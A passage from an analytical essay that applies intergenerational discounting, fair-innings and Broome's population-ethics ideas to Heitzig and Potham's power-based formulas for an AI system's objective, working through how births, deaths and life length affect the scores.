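Discounting by calendar date also favours older people over younger people who are alive at the same time. *Equity between overlapping generations* (Quiggin 2008) illustrates this with the common rate of 3 per cent a year. If generations are 25 years apart, the lifetime welfare of people over fifty counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. Heitzig and Potham's discount factor γ_r has a similar but milder effect. With one step a year and a factor of 0.99, a life that begins 25 years later has 78 per cent of the weight, and one that begins 50 years later has 61 per cent (own calculation).

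Economists often defend discounting by saying that people prefer to have good things sooner. Quiggin replies that this is a preference for having them when young rather than old, which is no reason to favour people who were born earlier. The complete-lives formula could allow for this by discounting each life from its start, although the published version discounts from the present. The time-slice formula can't do this because it applies the same discount factor to everyone alive in a given period.

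Quiggin also proves that, under certain assumptions, a ranking must give every generation equal weight. The two main assumptions are that an outcome is better if somebody's lifetime total of well-being rises and nobody's falls, and that it is better if the total in some period rises and no other period's total falls. Suppose the first person in the table gives up one unit in period 2 and the second person receives it, which leaves the total for period 2 unchanged. The second person then gives up a unit in period 3, which restores their old lifetime total, and the third person receives it. Neither step makes the outcome better or worse, so a unit counts as much for the third person as for the first.

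The proof covers only rules that are indifferent to inequality, because it assumes that a transfer between two people who share a period doesn't matter. It therefore applies to the special case in which ξ and η are both 1 and the two orders agree. It also assumes that a gain in one period fully makes up for a loss in another, which is doubtful for power. A designer who rejects both assumptions still has to explain why a grandmother's options should count for more than her granddaughter's.

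### Short lives and long ones

Suppose one person has 4 bits of power for thirty years and then dies, while another has 2 bits for eighty years. The shorter life is worse if we add up power over the years (120 bit-years against 160) but better if we average it (4 bits against 2).

An average can count survival as a loss. If the first person lived another fifty years with 2 bits, their average would fall from 4 to 2.75 (own calculation). A sum avoids this, but it lets extra bits make up for missing years. Another two thirds of a bit in each of the thirty years would raise the short life's total to 140, and it is hard to believe that this would make up for a fifth of the years the person lost.

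Heitzig and Potham suggest letting life expectancy inform a personal discount factor in the complete-lives formula, but they don't say how. One way is to choose the factor so that the weights of all future years add up to the number of years the person can expect to live, which gives 0.9875 for eighty years and about 0.967 for thirty. The table applies this to plain sums of bits (own calculation).

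| Measure | 30 years with 4 bits | 80 years with 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime sum | 120 | 160 |
| Yearly average | 4 | 2 |
| Discounted sum, if both expected to live for 80 years | 101 | 102 |
| Discounted sum, if each expected the life they had | 77 | 102 |
| Share of a normal life of 70 years with 2 bits | 86% | 114% |

With this discount factor, the result depends on what the system predicted. If it had given the early death a low probability, the two lives come out nearly equal, because discounting gives little weight to the years the first person missed. The factor can also count the risk of death twice. If the system's model of the world already includes a yearly chance of death of one in thirty, applying the discount as well shortens the effective horizon from thirty years to about fifteen (own calculation).

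The last row follows an idea from health economics. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, explores the feeling that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings", a normal span of health such as seventy years. On this view, anyone who dies earlier has been cheated, and anyone who lives longer is on borrowed time. The idea concerns a person's experience over a whole life and reflects an aversion to inequality. Williams adds that the quality of a life matters as well as its length, so the idea keeps its structure if health is replaced with power. He accepts what the idea implies for him, and *One and done?* quotes him putting old people like himself, who have flourished, among those who should expect less spending on their health.

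*Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) shows that a system can give priority to the young without a fixed span, by giving priority to people with worse lives. The paper discusses a choice between a patient of twenty and a patient of seventy, when the only available dose of a drug would give either of them ten more years. If each year counts as 1 and the value of a life is the square root of its total, the drug adds 1.0 for the younger patient and 0.6 for the older one (own calculation). The usual method in cost-benefit analysis, which is based on what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death, does not guarantee the young this priority.

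Some health economists don't look back over the whole life and instead use proportional shortfall, the share of a person's remaining healthy years that an illness will take. By this measure, a twenty-year-old who loses thirty of sixty expected healthy years and a seventy-year-old who loses five of ten have the same claim. According to *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives*, studies that asked people about hypothetical cases found their preferences closest to fair innings, with proportional shortfall next. For an AI system, proportional shortfall has the advantage of requiring no record of the person's past.

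Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, objects that age is a poor guide to how much someone has had. Old people's lives vary widely, partly because of injustices of race, class, gender and disability, so fairness can't justify giving the old low priority as a group. He accepts a limited role for age with children, since those who die in childhood are always among the worst off. The objection is at least as strong for power. A woman of eighty who spent fifty years under her husband's orders may have had fewer options than many people half her age.

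### What to enter for the dead and the unborn

The published formulas add up over a fixed list of humans and give no rule for births and deaths. One possible rule is to leave out anyone who isn't alive, but in the complete-lives formula this makes early death an improvement. With η = 2, each period with 3 bits adds 0.0156 to a person's total, where lower is better, so five periods add 0.08 and ten add 0.16 (own calculation). Adler and colleagues avoid this in their own model by giving a period after death a value of zero and assuming that every period of life is worth more. In the power formula, a missing period also adds zero, but every period of life makes the total worse.

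The formula also favours replacing people. If ξ is 2, the penalty is 0.024 for one person who lives for ten periods with 3 bits, but 0.012 in total for two people who live for five periods each, one after the other, with 3 bits (own calculation). The time-slice formula gives both cases the same penalty, because one person is alive with 3 bits in every period either way.

Broome, in *The value of living longer*, objects to moment-by-moment valuation on this ground, since most people think a longer life is better than two short ones. He considers adding each person's life expectancy to their score at every moment, and tests this on two societies in which two people are always alive. In the first, everybody lives for two years. In the second, one person lives for three years while people who live for a single year fill the other place. Life expectancies add up to four at every moment in both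 societies, so the method finds no difference. Yet over six years, twelve years of life are divided among six people in the first society and eight in the second. The method fails because it counts long-lived people at more moments.

Heitzig and Potham's individual power resembles the method Broome rejects, because it includes goals a person could reach later, and someone with longer to live can usually reach more. With ξ above 1, their formula may still favour the society of two-year lives, but the reason would be that the people alive together are more equal, not that longer lives are better.

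Another rule is to keep people on the list after death with 0 bits. The penalty is then 5.08 for someone who lives for five periods and is dead for the next five, against 0.16 for someone who lives through all ten (own calculation). The rule needs an end date, because the penalty for a dead person keeps growing as long as they are counted. If the system counts the same ten periods for everyone, including those before birth, the penalty for a person born in period 6 is also 5.08, so a late birth counts as much as an early death.

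A designer could borrow from fair innings and count missing periods as a cost only when they fall within a normal span that starts at birth. Living beyond the span would still add a little cost, so the system would have a slight reason not to help anyone reach a great age. It would be better to score each period of life by how far its cost falls below 1. A period with 3 bits would then be worth 0.98, a period after death would be worth 0, and living longer would never lower the score. The step that combines people's scores would now combine benefits instead of costs, so the designer would also have to rewrite it, for example by adding up square roots.

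Under all these versions, a living person with 0 bits of power scores no higher than a dead one. The woman in the care home, who is comfortable but decides nothing, could die without the system registering a loss. Power isn't the only thing that makes a life worth living, so the system would need a separate rule to protect life.

Applying the published formula to the dead would not solve the problem either, because it counts outcomes that happen without the person's help. Suppose a coin toss will decide between two outcomes on a dead man's list of goals, and another goal on the list has already been met. With γ_h at 0.9 and ζ at 2, the formula gives him about half a bit of power (own calculation).

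### Births in the time-slice formula

Present aggregate power, P, has a similar problem with births. Heitzig and Potham require that adding a person leave P unchanged only in the limit where that person's power is infinite, so the birth of anyone with finite power lowers P. Suppose two people have 3 bits each and ξ is 2, which makes P 5 bits. P falls to 4.4 bits if a third person is born with 3 bits, and to about −0.04 bits if that person is born with 0 bits instead (own calculation).

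This would affect a system that uses P as a limit on its actions. If the population doubles, each person needs another half a bit of power to keep P the same. A treatment that prevented children's deaths and so raised the population by 10 per cent could break the limit unless each person's power rose by about 0.07 bits (own calculation).

Deaths have the opposite effect if the system drops the dead from its list. The death of the least powerful person raises P the most, and a world without people has zero cost, the best possible score. Keeping the dead on the list with 0 bits removes this danger. With two people and ξ = η = 2, a period after both have died costs 4, while a period in which both have 3 bits costs 0.001 (own calculation). If the list also included everyone who might ever be born, each birth would lower the cost, and the system would have a reason to bring about as many people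 as possible.

Population ethics studies how to value outcomes with different numbers of people. A single birth is enough to raise its problems in Heitzig and Potham's formula, though they expect such problems to arise "in very large contexts".

### When adding a person makes things better

Broome's *Weighing Lives* offers a way to set the missing rule. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Broome uses two neutral levels. At the neutral level for continuing to live, which he counts as zero well-being, it is neither better nor worse for a person to go on living. At the neutral level for adding a life, it is neither better nor worse that a new person exists. Broome sets this second level above zero, so a life can be worth living for the person without making the world better.

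To apply this to power, a designer could subtract a constant from each person's cost. If the neutral level is 1 bit and ξ is 2, the constant is 0.25. The birth of someone who will have 3 bits then lowers the total cost by 0.23, and the birth of someone who will have 0 bits raises it by 0.75. This works only if η is 1. With η = 2, the formula squares each period's total, so a negative total would count as a cost (own calculation).

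Bykvist (2007) points out that, on Broome's theory, a population in which everyone has a very good life is worse than a much bigger one in which everyone is just above the neutral level. With power, the bigger population doesn't need to be as large, because the formula adds so little for power beyond the first few bits. With a neutral level of 1 bit, about 7,600 people with 1.1 bits each would outrank 1,000 people with 4 bits each (own calculation). According to Vallentyne's *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, the theory also treats the neutral level for adding a life as vague. A program needs a definite number, and a small change in it could reverse the ranking.

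Many people would say instead that adding a person is usually neutral, at any reasonable level of well-being. Broome argues that this can't be right if neutral means equally good. Suppose a child could be born and have either 2 bits of power or 3. If both worlds were as good as the world without the child, they would be as good as each other, but the world in which the child has 3 bits is better. Rabinowicz, in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, defends a version of the intuition on which the worlds with and without the child are incommensurable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. Broome worries that neutrality then becomes "greedy" and cancels out real harms. For example, an action that took a bit of power from A and also led to a birth might no longer count as worse than doing nothing.

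A designer might prefer to keep births out of the system's objective and judge actions only by their effects on people who will exist in any case. The system would then not aim to raise or lower the number of births, but it would still influence that number. Broome notes that people tend to have fewer children as death rates fall, so a system that only helped people live longer would also change how many are born.
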